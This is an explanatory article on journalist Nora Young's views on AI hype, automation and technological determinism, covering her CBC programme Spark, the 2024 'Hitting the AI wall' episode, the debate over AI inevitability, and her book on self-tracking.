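# Nora Young on AI hype, automation and technological determinism

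## Nora Young's work and where her views are recorded

Nora Young is a Canadian journalist and broadcaster who spent most of her career covering how technology affects society. She created *Spark*, a weekly programme and podcast about technology and culture on CBC Radio, Canada's public radio service, and hosted it from September 2007 to September 2024. She then reported on technology for CBC until she retired in August 2026. In her work, she repeatedly asked how far to believe technology companies' promises, and whether a new technology's effects come from the technology itself or from how people decide to use it.

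### Career

Young took a master's degree in political science at McGill University. In Communitech's *When tech meets culture, sparks fly*, an interview from early 2012, she recalled studying technology "mostly from a political and philosophical point of view". In the early 1990s she freelanced for *Brand X*, a CBC Radio programme for younger listeners that lasted one season. Its producers then started *Definitely Not the Opera*, a long Saturday magazine show about popular culture. Young auditioned and became its first host in 1994, with very little experience by her own account. According to a University of Toronto biography, she often covered new media and technology on the show. She stayed for eight years. Sook-Yin Lee took over in September 2002 and was still the host when CBC announced the end of the show's 22-year run, as reported in iNFOnews' *CBC Radio One's 'DNTO (Definitely Not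 The Opera)' ending its run*.

Young then formally left CBC but still did a good deal of work for it. In early 2007 she pitched *Spark* to CBC executives Jennifer McGuire and Chris Boyce, who let her make a pilot, and the programme went on air that September. In 2012 she published *The Virtual Self*, a book about the data people generate as they live. When *Spark* ended after 17 seasons, she became senior technology reporter with CBC's visual investigations unit. Young writes on her website that she researched artificial intelligence and misinformation after *Spark* ended.

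### How Spark worked

Episodes ran for a little under an hour. Young opened with a short introduction to the theme, interviewed guests, and connected the clips with links, which are sentences that paraphrase one speaker and lead into the next.

In its first years the programme also used contributions from its audience before broadcast, which was unusual for radio at the time. Jasmyn Burke described the process in *Lighting a Spark*, a report from March 2008. A producer posted an idea on the programme's blog with a question, such as whether readers had a funny story about helping a parent with technology. After about a week, she collected the comments and edited them into material that Young used in her interviews. The finished interviews went up on the blog for more comments, and the broadcast episode combined all of this material. Listeners could also phone in, or use a wiki (a website anyone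 can edit) to propose topics and questions for coming guests. In February 2008 the team put a script online and based a whole episode, "The Collaboration Show", on what the audience did with it.

The team sometimes published unedited interview audio too. One guest wrote in *When our vacuum clears are talking to each other*, on ruk.ca, that his full interview was online the day he recorded it, well before the edited episode aired. Listeners could therefore check what the editing had left out.

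Young worked this way because she thought a presenter should give up some of her "know-it-all control", since people in the audience might know more about a subject than she did. Burke wondered whether a self-selecting group of CBC listeners could ever prove more popular than trained journalists. That doubt seems fair, because people who comment on a technology blog don't represent the whole country. Young's co-producer Dan Misener told Burke how much he liked that she could cut in the middle of an interview to a question someone had posted on the blog. So at least in the early seasons, a question in Young's voice may have come from a listener, which makes it harder to work out what Young herself thinks.

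### Whose words count as hers

Young's book and signed articles are the best evidence of her views because she chose the words and had time to revise them.

Young's views are also recorded in talks and interviews where someone else asks the questions. The Communitech conversation is the fullest of these. In Vancouver Is Awesome's *From Now Conference Preview* (2014) she answered questions about connected cities, and in Speakers Spotlight's *Spotlight On* (2013) she discussed how she approaches an audience. These sources give her own words, but in friendly settings where the interviewers had little reason to press her on a weak point. Communitech, an organisation for technology companies in Ontario, was about to present her as a keynote speaker. The Vancouver interviewer, Nikolas Badminton, was the curator of the conference he was previewing, and Speakers Spotlight is the agency that handles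 her bookings. All three interviews date from 2012 to 2014, about a decade before chatbots made AI a daily subject, so applying them to AI requires an inference that Young may not accept.

Even Young's first-person answers need some care, because some are jokes or hopes rather than predictions. Badminton asked for a big prediction for the years up to 2045, the reported date of the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence escapes human control. Young jokingly replied that she planned on reaching it on February 7th, 2044. In the same interview she described the kind of city she would like to see, then added that this was more how she "hoped" things would be than how she "saw" them.

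Some potentially useful recordings are public mainly as summaries, which indicate the topics Young discussed but not her conclusions. Broadcasting Canada (2014) interviewed her about her life in journalism, the creation of *Spark* and the unanswered questions about technology that most intrigued her, but the published description doesn't include those questions. CreativeMornings lists a lecture she gave on the virtual self, privacy, cyber activism and open data. CBC's listing for the *BONUS* episode "A Farewell" covers only that Young and the producer Michelle Parise chatted about 17 years of making the programme and played messages from special guests.

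Host framing, meaning what a presenter puts into introductions, questions and links, carries even less weight. It is a fair guide to what she thinks worth asking but a poor one to what she believes, partly because of CBC policy. CBC's *Journalistic Standards and Practices*, as they stood in 2007, required the broadcaster to be impartial and to "project an image of impartiality". CBC later told journalists to keep personal opinions on controversial subjects off social media accounts that mention their CBC jobs, according to iMediaEthics' *CBC updates Journalistic Standards & Practices for 'Accountability & Transparency'*. However, in CBC's *Annual Report 2010-2011* (2011), the office that reviewed complaints pointed out that neither it nor the standards directly covered hosts on contract. It is unclear whether this gap applied to Young, because she had formally left CBC before she came back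 with *Spark*. Either way, a presenter who stays neutral on air may hold a firm opinion, so her silence should not count as agreement with a guest.

Young's summaries of her guests' views can easily be mistaken for her own opinions. Her guest in a 2024 episode of the CBC programme, on the supply of training data for AI, was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Marcus called the approach productive but also "a blind alley". In one of her linking passages, Young told listeners that the models released since GPT-4, OpenAI's system of March 2023, were "not really any better". She was summarising Marcus, since the sentence before begins with "Gary says" and the sentence after credits him again. Models did get much better after 2024, so listing the line among Young's opinions would blame her for a forecast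 she had only reported.

In the same interview, Young said "This is what I've wondered" and asked whether text written by AI would end up in the training data of later models anyway, simply because it was filling the internet. The worry was clearly her own, but her question doesn't show that she thought the problem would cripple the technology. Software produced the transcript in circulation, which has no speaker labels and contains errors. For example, it breaks up the year in "March 2023", so that GPT-4 seems to have come out in 2020.

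Episode descriptions are the weakest evidence of Young's views. Some stay close to what she said on air. The listing for the training-data episode, which CBC's *Spark* page titles "Hitting the AI wall", repeats her spoken introduction almost word for word. But a team made the programme, and the descriptions are unsigned and written to attract listeners. At the end of August 2024, CBC advertised an episode by saying that "we speed ever faster toward an AI world" and asking whether true agency would matter there so long as people believed they had it. A reader who took this as Young's opinion would think she held nearly the opposite of the position she gave when interviewers asked her directly.

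### Hype, automation and determinism

AI hype means claims about what AI can do, or soon will do, that go beyond the evidence, often made by people who profit when others believe them. A technology can be both useful and hyped. Young used the word this way in 2014, when she told Vancouver Is Awesome that there was "a ton of hype" about the Internet of Things but also "real potential". The Internet of Things is the practice of putting sensors and network connections into everyday objects.

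Automation means having machines or software do tasks that people did before. Most jobs involve many tasks, and a machine that takes over one of them may end the job, change it or barely affect it.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to the result. In its strong form, technology determines social outcomes whatever people would prefer, while in the weak form it makes some outcomes more likely. The social choice view is that laws, design, ownership and use determine how a technology affects people, so the same technology can have different effects in different places.

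Supermarket self-checkout machines illustrate the three views. On the strong view, once scanners are cheap enough, shops will replace their cashiers, and the only question left is how the cashiers find other work. On the weak view, cheap scanners give every shop a reason to cut cashiers' hours, so more shops will cut them, but some won't. On the social choice view, the outcome depends on who owns the shop, what the union contract allows, whether the law requires a staffed till, and whether customers put up with the machine. One chain might dismiss its cashiers while another with identical machines moves them to the shop floor.

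The strong form is the easiest to refute, since one clear case of the same machine leading to a different outcome is enough. The weak form survives such cases because it requires only a tendency. It is also compatible with the social choice view, since rules and decisions can push against a tendency. The two sides then disagree about how far a law or a contract can shift the odds. Competition is the best reason to think that the shift is sometimes small. A shopkeeper who keeps every cashier may lose customers to a rival who employs fewer and charges lower prices. She then has little choice, even if a legislature that binds both shops has plenty.

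### What Young said she was trying to do

Young told Communitech that *Spark* filled a gap. She said there was already good reporting on security, the technology business and new products, but little on how technology shapes culture "and vice-versa". She blamed the way newsrooms sort stories into business, lifestyle or front-page news, because a lot of ordinary life fits none of those categories. She thought she had a knack for spotting trends early and connecting them. That skill is useful in a presenter, but connecting trends doesn't show whether each one is real.

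She also objected to the habit of dividing people into technophiles and technophobes and calling anyone who asks how a technology is used a Luddite. When asked whether her view of technology and culture was positive or sceptical, she answered "Neither and both." She told Speakers Spotlight that she wanted listeners to learn something, feel something and have a good laugh in every episode. She liked to speak at the start of a conference so that people could adapt or challenge her themes in the sessions that followed.

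These views rest on an argument about timing, which she made in 2012 and again in 2014. People stop noticing a technology once they are used to it. "We all use chairs, we all use pens," she said, but nobody calls these things, or books, technology. While a tool is new, people are still arguing over the norms for its use, and that is when they can "really shape the tools, as they shape us". This adds a time limit to the social choice view. But people also know least about what a tool will do while it is new, so they may be least able to use their influence well when they have the most of it.

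Her phrase describes influence in both directions, and in its second half she concedes something to weak determinism. She concedes more elsewhere in the Communitech interview. She argued that schools and workplaces developed largely in response to how information used to move, that this "ecosystem" had now totally changed, and that society was trying to run new information technologies with old institutions. On that account, technology changes first and institutions have to catch up, which is close to how a determinist would describe it. But she did not treat the result as fixed, and spoke of people still working out how to change the underlying systems. In 2012, she seems to have thought that technology exerts real pressure and that people have a say in how they respond to it.

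Young thought that how much say people have in technology depends on who builds it. In 2012 she was more optimistic than before because she saw innovation as "dispersed" and "non-hierarchical", no longer driven only by companies like IBM and Microsoft. Twelve years later, introducing the episode with Marcus, she described Google, Meta and OpenAI as racing to build ever more powerful systems.

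## Her scepticism about the technology industry's claims

Young described that race in the opening minutes of "Hitting the AI wall", the *Spark* episode from spring 2024 that is the fullest public record of how she handled AI companies' claims. She began by crediting deep learning with "everything from image recognition to" ChatGPT. Deep learning means training software on huge numbers of examples instead of writing rules for it. Young asked whether companies had obtained those examples fairly, and whether they could keep improving their systems the same way once the good examples ran out.

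Those doubts are much narrower than a belief that AI doesn't work, and she phrased most of them as questions. Her 2014 remark about the Internet of Things was just as measured.

### The data wall

A large language model learns by predicting the next word in text, most of which people wrote. Developers had found that larger models trained on more text performed better, so the supply of text matters. In her introduction to CBC's episode, Young said that high-quality information made by people "is finite", and that companies had once thought of the internet as an endless source. The programme then cited press reports that a team at OpenAI had transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, and that Meta had discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to get access to its books.

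Figures released that June support her premise. O'Brien (2024), in *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*, reported a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that developers would run out of public text between 2026 and 2032. Epoch found that the amount of text used to train models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Meta had just said that it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three more years of growth at Epoch's rate would bring that to about 234 trillion, and people don't write new text nearly that fast. However, two years earlier Epoch had expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. It chose a later date after developers learned to get more out of the text they had, sometimes by training on it several times. The newer dates could slip for the same reason.

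Marcus, Young's first guest, said that text is finite and that models had improved enormously between 2020 and 2023, but that the gains had since tailed off. He thought they imitate what people would probably say, so they handle questions that many people have asked but stumble on unfamiliar ones, and that more data wouldn't fix this. His children, aged nine and eleven, could pick up a new game after seeing the rules once. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks, the software behind deep learning, with symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs reason from explicit facts and rules. He roughly estimated that the field had spent $50 billion to $100 billion on neural networks and about 2% as much on everything else. The transcript quotes Young as saying "I've argued for" such a hybrid, but she must have said "you've", because she was asking Marcus about his own proposal.

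Companies can also train models on synthetic data, which is data generated by software. This practice is the one technical worry that Young raised as her own. She told Marcus that people had compared it to inbreeding and asked what he thought of the analogy. He preferred the term echo chamber, in which one company's model makes a mistake and another company's model learns it. In his example, which he warned he might have slightly wrong, an OpenAI system said that no African country begins with K, and Google then trained on the answer. Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, told O'Brien that training on AI output was like photocopying a photocopy.

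Her last guest, Ari Morcos, disagreed that the shortage was so serious. He ran Datology AI, a start-up that helps companies choose training data. A model learns almost nothing from most data, he said, because it has already been trained on something similar. Elephants look much alike, so a model needs few pictures of them, while dogs vary so much that it needs many. By keeping only as much repetition as each subject requires, his company could cut the data needed for training to between a quarter and a half of the usual amount. He added that most of the world's data is private, and he saw plenty of opportunity in getting hold of it.

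Both men had something to gain from being believed. Morcos was selling a remedy for the problem he described, and Marcus had a book coming out and had long campaigned for a rival approach.

Young was harder on Morcos than on Marcus. She asked Morcos whether machine learning didn't depend on large amounts of messy data, and whether a model didn't also need to know "what mostly happens". Her questions to Marcus mostly helped him make his case. She suggested that hitting a wall might be a good thing for a while, and he agreed that a short slowdown could push the field towards something sturdier. She also reminded him that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the era of relying on giant models was ending. This was a shrewd point, since Altman had little reason to run down his own product. But Altman had added that developers would improve the models in other ways, which is at least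 as consistent with Morcos's optimism as with Marcus's pessimism. Young never asked Marcus what result would change his mind, which was probably the most important question to ask about his forecast.

### The people behind the data

Between the two AI researchers, Young played an interview about music with Inongo Lumumba-Kassongo, a professor at Brown University who raps under the name Samus. They discussed FN Meka, an animated rapper whose creators promoted him as an AI artist. Lumumba-Kassongo said the creators had never made clear what the AI did. A Black rapper, Kyle the Hooligan, had voiced the character and not received proper payment. She thought the creators wanted the association with AI because it suggested innovation, which record labels would want to invest in.

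FN Meka was a clear case of AI hype, but Young only partly recognised it. In her linking passage she called the character's origins "ethically dubious", one of the few outright judgements she made in the episode. She then said that Capitol Records' contract with FN Meka in 2022 was the first between a major label and an "AI-generated" artist. The term "AI-generated" was the promoters' description, which her guest had questioned about two minutes earlier. Capitol dropped the character within months.

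Young observed that public discussion had centred on stars such as Drake and The Weeknd, and asked who really stood to lose. Her wording suggests she expected to hear about struggling musicians. Lumumba-Kassongo replied that stars were the most exposed for now, because a cloned voice is worth money only if people recognise it. She said newcomers would suffer later if labels decided software was a better investment than human artists. Lumumba-Kassongo had found ChatGPT's attempt at a verse in her own style childish. Voice filters troubled her more, because a real person raps the verse and the software only changes whose voice it seems to be.

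Young also asked whether AI music conflicts with the long history of people using songs to document their lives and work through their feelings. This question would matter just as much if the software were flawless, so it has little to do with hype.

### Looking back and looking for hope

In May 2024 Young revisited the programme's first reports on AI, social media and virtual work in "The First Time We Covered ...". In its listing, CBC joked about how little the topics had changed by asking "Is it 2007 or 2024?" Perhaps journalists had to return to these topics because the industry kept making promises it couldn't keep. Or perhaps the technologies became as important as their early promoters had said, in which case sceptics would need to explain why they doubted them. The second explanation seems closer to the truth for AI and social media. CBC did not state in its summary which explanation,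 if either, Young favoured.

In another retrospective, on 1 January 2023, *Spark* replayed interviews with people who had been "eerily predictive" about social media and algorithms. In *CBC Interview as Part of Spark Retrospective*, the artist Ben Grosser lists himself, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and the technology critic Evgeny Morozov among them. Replaying only the guests who turned out to be right doesn't show how often the programme's guests were right. Critics of technology can gain an undeserved reputation this way, just as companies can.

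Two other episodes were deliberately hopeful. In its 600th, Spark's *Surprising reasons to be optimistic in 2024*, the programme admitted that everyday technology was "littered with disinformation, bad behaviour and privacy violations", then offered reasons for optimism ranging from quantum computing to what people can learn from video games. Quantum computing is an odd choice for anyone who distrusts promises on principle, because most of its value still lay in the future. The last new episode, Spark's *Three reasons to be hopeful about the future of tech*, came out in June 2024. The producers wrote that Young had wanted it to be "forward-facing and positive" rather than a look back. Their description doesn't give the three reasons, so it shows the tone she chose but not her argument, and almost any presenter might choose a hopeful tone for a farewell.

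Even so, the episodes with which Young ended 17 years of broadcasting fit a journalist who distrusts the industry's claims but likes much of the technology better than one who thinks technology is bad in itself. She also seems to worry about what people lose when the software does what its makers promised. Late in 2024 she shared a Bluesky post which argued that "Writing is thinking" and that students who let AI outline their reading skip the part that teaches them. A repost is not a statement of her own, but it raises the same concern as her question about songwriting.

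### Disinformation and extinction risk

On her website, Young writes that her research focuses on AI and on misinformation and disinformation. In January 2025 she reposted a news report about a study of medical misinformation. The researchers found that a language model was compromised even when false material made up only 0.001% of its training data. No CBC story from 2024 to 2026 on AI or disinformation has turned up under Young's byline, although some of her research may have gone into colleagues' work.

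The problem she chose to study has grown. Steel (2026), in *Stolen Faces*, documented at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that aimed divisive videos about the trade war with the United States at Canadians. The operators took real influencers' faces, gave them AI voices and redrew their lips to match scripts that AI had often written. Between 7 August and the report's publication on 12 November 2026, they posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million views, though views don't show that anyone changed their mind. The fakes show why a sceptic of AI hype can't treat AI as useless, since the worry about disinformation depends on the software being good enough to fool people.

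Young's website, her Bluesky posts and her own part in "Hitting the AI wall" contain nothing on whether AI might cause human extinction, or on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. The episode does include a short clip in which an unnamed speaker mocks the idea that AI systems might "decide they don't need us anymore". The clip plays during a station break, just before Young reintroduces herself, and a reader of the unlabelled transcript could easily mistake it for her opinion.

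### Have sceptics underrated AI?

In remarks quoted by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, the *New York Times* technology columnist Kevin Roose compared sceptics who call AI useless to an antinuclear movement that denies fission is real. He accepted that AI does harm and will do more, but thought that preventing that harm takes "a clear view of the technology and what it can and can't do".

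Young never called AI useless, and even Marcus told her it was "amazing". But a milder version of Roose's complaint applies to the episode. Marcus spoke for about twenty minutes and Morcos for about thirteen, and a listener could reasonably have concluded that progress had stalled and that there was time to spare.

Language models kept improving after the episode. In July 2025, little more than a year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which is a gold-medal score. Marcus had praised an earlier DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry, to Young because it solved some Olympiad problems with the kind of hybrid he favoured. The 2025 models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a separate symbolic program.

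This counts strongly against Marcus, who had told Young that these systems "really can't reason reliably" and had even used mathematics as his example of a subject where synthetic data would help only so much. He could reply that developers succeeded by changing their methods, as he had urged, and a contest result can't settle whether that is true. Young's premise that good human text is finite still holds. But the inference that models would stop improving as it ran short was wrong, and Morcos was more accurate on that point.

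He has a better record on promises about timing. He reminded Young that in 2016 he and a few others had warned that driverless cars might not be as close as people thought. Investors put in $100 billion anyway, by his figure, and eight years later the cars still struggled with oddly placed traffic cones and hand-lettered signs. Yet when he said this, Waymo's driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco. The promises of 2016 were years early, but dismissing the technology because of them would also have been a mistake.

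## Automation and AI as social choices

Predictions about when driverless cars will work leave out who decides where they may drive. Young's partial answer to such questions was that people could shape a tool while it was still new. On her website, she says she is motivated by how "changing technology and design" shapes the way people understand themselves. By naming design next to technology, she suggests that someone's decisions are built into the machine, but she doesn't say there who makes those decisions or how much they can change.

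### Whom Young holds responsible

In 2019 Young gave a talk for *The Walrus*, a Canadian magazine, called "Why is technology making living worse?" No written account of her answer has turned up, so it is unclear from the talk whether she blames technology itself or the way companies build and sell it. The title suggests that technology is to blame, but organisers often write or sharpen a speaker's title, and Young could have answered the question by blaming companies. For example, an app may keep people scrolling because its maker earns more from advertising the longer they stay, while the same phone could just as easily run an app that stops after ten minutes.

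Young was more explicit about personal data. The organisers of Babel 2.0, a conference in November 2022, quoted her as saying that the answers on regulating and protecting data will lie with "lawyers, governments, and privacy scholars", and that "we also need to step up". She was saying that institutions and the public ought to act, which doesn't mean they always have the power to.

Young's list does not include employers. In most workplaces, the employer decides whether a machine replaces a worker or helps one, and none of Young's known statements deals with that decision. The management scholar David Weitzner addressed it in an interview with The Tyee (2025). He said that no business plan could have saved video rental shops from streaming, but that companies can still decide "if, how and when" to bring AI into their work. He thought large technology companies feared this freedom because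 they had spent so much on the current version of AI and needed to sell it as it was.

*Spark* covered automation several times in 2024, but the surviving descriptions are in the programme's words, not Young's. The title of the 12 April episode, "Should robots work for us or with us?", offers two ways to organise work. In the description, CBC asked whether "we" are "ready for robots among us", which assumes that robots will arrive. Neither mentions robots that work instead of people, which is probably what most workers worry about. University of Toronto Engineering reports that, for another episode, Young asked Andrew Goldenberg, who runs a robotics laboratory in Toronto, why researchers are so keen to copy the human form. Her question treats a robot's shape as the designers' choice, since a robot can do tasks such as sorting parcels without looking human.

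In its description of a March 2024 episode about work, CBC asked whether "the language of inevitable automation" hides a continuing need for human skills. This objection to inevitability has little to do with choice. If machines can't do a job, it survives whatever anyone decides, but it is in danger once they can. AI has improved so much since then that this defence of human work is now weaker than one based on what people are free to decide. The programme came closer to the social choice view in February, when it contrasted Big Tech's promise to solve people's problems with people's own ability to imagine "the futures we want".

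"Being Human Now: Control", which first ran in June 2024 and again that August, raised a problem for the social choice view. CBC suggested in its listing that convincing ourselves we have control, even when we don't, might be the most uniquely human trait. If so, people may feel they are choosing a technology when somebody else has already decided. For example, a nurse who can pick either of two AI note-taking programs, but can't refuse both, has a choice that hardly matters. Young's own view of this is not on record.

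### One technique in two workplaces

Young's scattered remarks fit a short argument, reconstructed here. People can use the same technique in different ways, and those with power choose which. Therefore the technique alone doesn't determine the outcome.

In *AI CEOs Are Lying About the Future of Work*, an Info-Tech Research Group podcast episode, the *Financial Times* journalist Sarah O'Connor argued that AI is reshaping jobs in ways that can either empower people or turn them into "human robots". She drew on months of reporting from Amazon warehouses, Swedish mines, hospitals and other workplaces.

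Suppose two warehouses buy the same software, which tracks where every item is, shows workers what to fetch next and records how long each trip takes. The first manager sets a time limit for each trip and dismisses people who miss it too often, so the software serves to supervise workers. The second sets no limits, lets each crew choose the order of its trips, and uses the records to find shelves that strain people's backs, so the same software serves more as a guide to the building.

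As with the supermarkets and their cashiers, competition may not let both managers carry on. In an invented example, each worker costs $40,000 a year and fetches 200,000 items in the strict warehouse but only 180,000 in the relaxed one. Labour then costs 20 cents an item in the strict warehouse and about 22 cents in the relaxed one, so the relaxed manager may lose customers. But replacing a worker might also cost $5,000, and the strict warehouse might replace its whole staff every year while the relaxed one replaces a fifth. The cost per item would then be 22.5 cents in the strict warehouse and 22.8 cents in the relaxed one, and the relaxed manager could probably survive.

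The argument is sound, but it shows only that the software alone doesn't determine how the warehouse treats its workers. The software and the market together might sometimes determine it.

### The case for inevitability

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a much stronger claim in *The future of AI is already written*, published by Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They compare civilisation to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor.

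Barnett and colleagues first cite evidence that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They also note that the Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact before Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies. They conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

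The second line of evidence is that competition puts anyone who abstains at a disadvantage. The authors accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but they say this was easy because coal, gas and oil could do the same job. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because no alternative came close, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and failed within five years.

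Human cloning seems to be an exception, since the world has so far declined to do it. Barnett and colleagues reply that a single generation's restraint proves little, because cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a real advantage. They say AI would bring quick benefits in almost every industry, and a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

They apply this to work by comparing two ways to clean a room. A better vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm helps a cleaner, but a person still has to be there. A robot that does the whole job doesn't need a person there, so a manufacturer could build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. They expect AI to help workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, and to replace them in the long run.

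The relaxed warehouse manager's method survives because it costs only slightly more per item than her rival's. If a third warehouse used robots that fetched items for five cents each, both managers would have to adopt robots too or close, however well they treated their staff.

### The case against inevitability

Simultaneous invention supports a weaker conclusion than the one the Mechanize essay draws from it. It shows that no single inventor was indispensable, since Gray would have invented the telephone if Bell hadn't. But Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law, for the same customers, so their shared society could explain the coincidence as well as a fixed order of discovery could. The Aztec comparison is meant to answer this objection.

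In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Luke Drago argues that the comparison points the other way. The Aztecs knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but they didn't use it for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but still loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He accepts that wheels would have been more efficient, and argues that a society can leave a better available technique unused, which shouldn't happen if efficiency alone determines what societies use.

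Drago's best example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels once had no good substitute, but people who worried about the climate put money, subsidies and talent into renewables before renewables could compete on price, and now they can. Barnett and colleagues say a technology is easy to restrain when substitutes exist, but Drago shows that people can create a substitute on purpose. He wants developers to do the same by building AI that helps people finish tasks instead of replacing them. He thinks they need to start soon, because the market for such tools depends on ordinary people still having wages to spend.

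Drago also objects that Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company. He says nobody needs to work for something that will happen anyway. This objection is weaker, because Mechanize believes full automation would bring cures and great wealth, which is a good reason to want it earlier even if it is certain to come. But if earlier automation would save many lives, as it suggests, then choices about speed matter a great deal, and its opponents can reasonably care about speed too.

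Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in a 2026 interview with Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation, that people build AI and so have options, "starting with the option of not building it". She said people talk about AI as if it were the weather and all they could do was decide whether to take an umbrella, a view she called "completely wrong and false". In her view, investors also have options, since money that pension funds and governments put into AI can't go to anything else. Developers can also build AI from rules, plans and causal relations instead of huge amounts of data, she said, and she thought such systems were easier to understand and regulate.

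In her view, believing that something is inevitable also helps make it so, because people who think they can't change it don't try. That seems plausible, particularly for politicians deciding whether to work on a law. But people can't necessarily stop AI just because they make it. Drivers cause traffic jams, but one driver can't end a jam by leaving. Dignum told Carnegie Council that "a very small group of people" makes most of the decisions about AI. A small group could agree to stop more easily than a large one, but if one company stopped alone, a rival could continue.

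She seems to recognise this difficulty, since she wants international agencies to take up the most urgent questions. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a related criticism of the Mechanize essay. He accepts that humanity is poorly coordinated today, but thinks it is getting better at acting on shared intentions, and that a civilisation that could do so could choose its technologies. This is a good reply to the claim that steering is impossible, but it gives much less reason to expect that countries will coordinate in time.

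Nuclear weapons, the essay's own test case, do not clearly support either side. Nine countries have them, and many others could build them but have not. Some of the countries without them rely on an ally's weapons, so they may have given up little by not building their own. Still, treaties and pressure have affected how far the bomb has spread, though nobody has managed to abolish it.

### Deployment and the long run

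Much of this dispute comes from treating two questions as one. The first is whether choices shape where people use a technology, for what purposes and under which rules. The second is whether choices can change its long-run course and prevent it from ever becoming universal when it otherwise would.

The two sides disagree less about deployment than they seem to. Barnett and colleagues object only to the idea that humanity could forgo a technology with large and quick advantages, and accept that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Weitzner's point about companies and O'Connor's about workplaces are compatible with that. The main disagreement is about the long run, where Dignum thinks people could decide not to build AI and Mechanize does not.

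Nearly all of Young's own statements are about deployment. She spoke of norms for new tools and regulation for data, and both assume that the tools exist and will stay. She doesn't appear to have said publicly whether a society could permanently refuse a technology.

California offered a clear test of the deployment question in November 2026. Waymo had been running driverless taxis on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On 5 November, three of the cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

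From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. A spokesman quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Similar incidents had happened on 18 May, and the restrictions and fixes that followed did not prevent new ones. Waymo stressed that the construction-site incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

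The ban changed what the cars did, although their capabilities stayed the same. A Waymo that could legally carry a passenger down Route 101 on 10 November could not do so a day later, solely because of a condition on a permit. The company then paused freeway rides in its other markets, although Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the order covered only California. The government and the company decided where the cars could go, and passengers had no direct say in either decision.

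The case can't show that choices alter the long-run course of driverless cars. The department acted because the cars were failing at part of their job, and even a determinist expects a faulty product to be delayed until its maker fixes it. KQED reports that the order will last only until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo said it would keep testing with trained specialists in the meantime, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

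All of this fits the picture of a barrier in a stream. A real counterexample to Mechanize's argument would be a state that kept driverless cars off its freeways for decades after they had become safer and cheaper than human drivers, even though its neighbours allowed them, and whose voters and businesses accepted the disadvantages. If they gave in after a few years, Dignum's view would be harder to defend. Driverless taxis are too new for any state to have faced that test.

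## Data, cities, daily life and the environment

*The Virtual Self*, published in April 2012, is Young's longest argument that people can influence a technology while it is new. The book is about self-tracking, or recording data about one's own behaviour, location, health or mood. Some people do this on purpose by logging meals or runs, while others do it just by carrying a phone.

### Why people track themselves

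Young got interested in self-tracking after *Spark* interviewed Nicholas Felton, who publishes annual reports of statistics about his own life. In the interview *Ever wondered why we share so much information about ourselves*, she told the magazine *Maclean's* that phones might soon make everyone a self-tracker like Felton. She thought people tracked themselves partly to change their habits and partly to turn their lives into a story, so that life didn't feel like "just one damn thing after another". In her view, they might once have kept a diary, but people now trust numbers more.

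In the book she coined the term "auto-reportage" for this constant recording of tastes, moods and whereabouts. She compared a status update to the tiny creatures in *Horton Hears a Who* calling out that they exist, and denied that it was narcissism. She thought tracking satisfied apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in random data, by giving people a sense that their days form a meaningful whole. But someone who tracks twenty things can compare 190 pairs, and if one pair in twenty looks related by chance alone, nine or ten of the patterns will be meaningless.

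Young's historical model was Benjamin Franklin, who listed the virtues he wanted and marked his lapses in a book. He hoped to find the book free of marks after thirteen weeks of daily examination. Young wrote that today's trackers share his idea of the self as "a project to be undertaken and observed". But she told Alang (2012), in *Being and Not Being Here and There*, that Franklin was examining his heart, while people now are "pushing the self out into virtual space".

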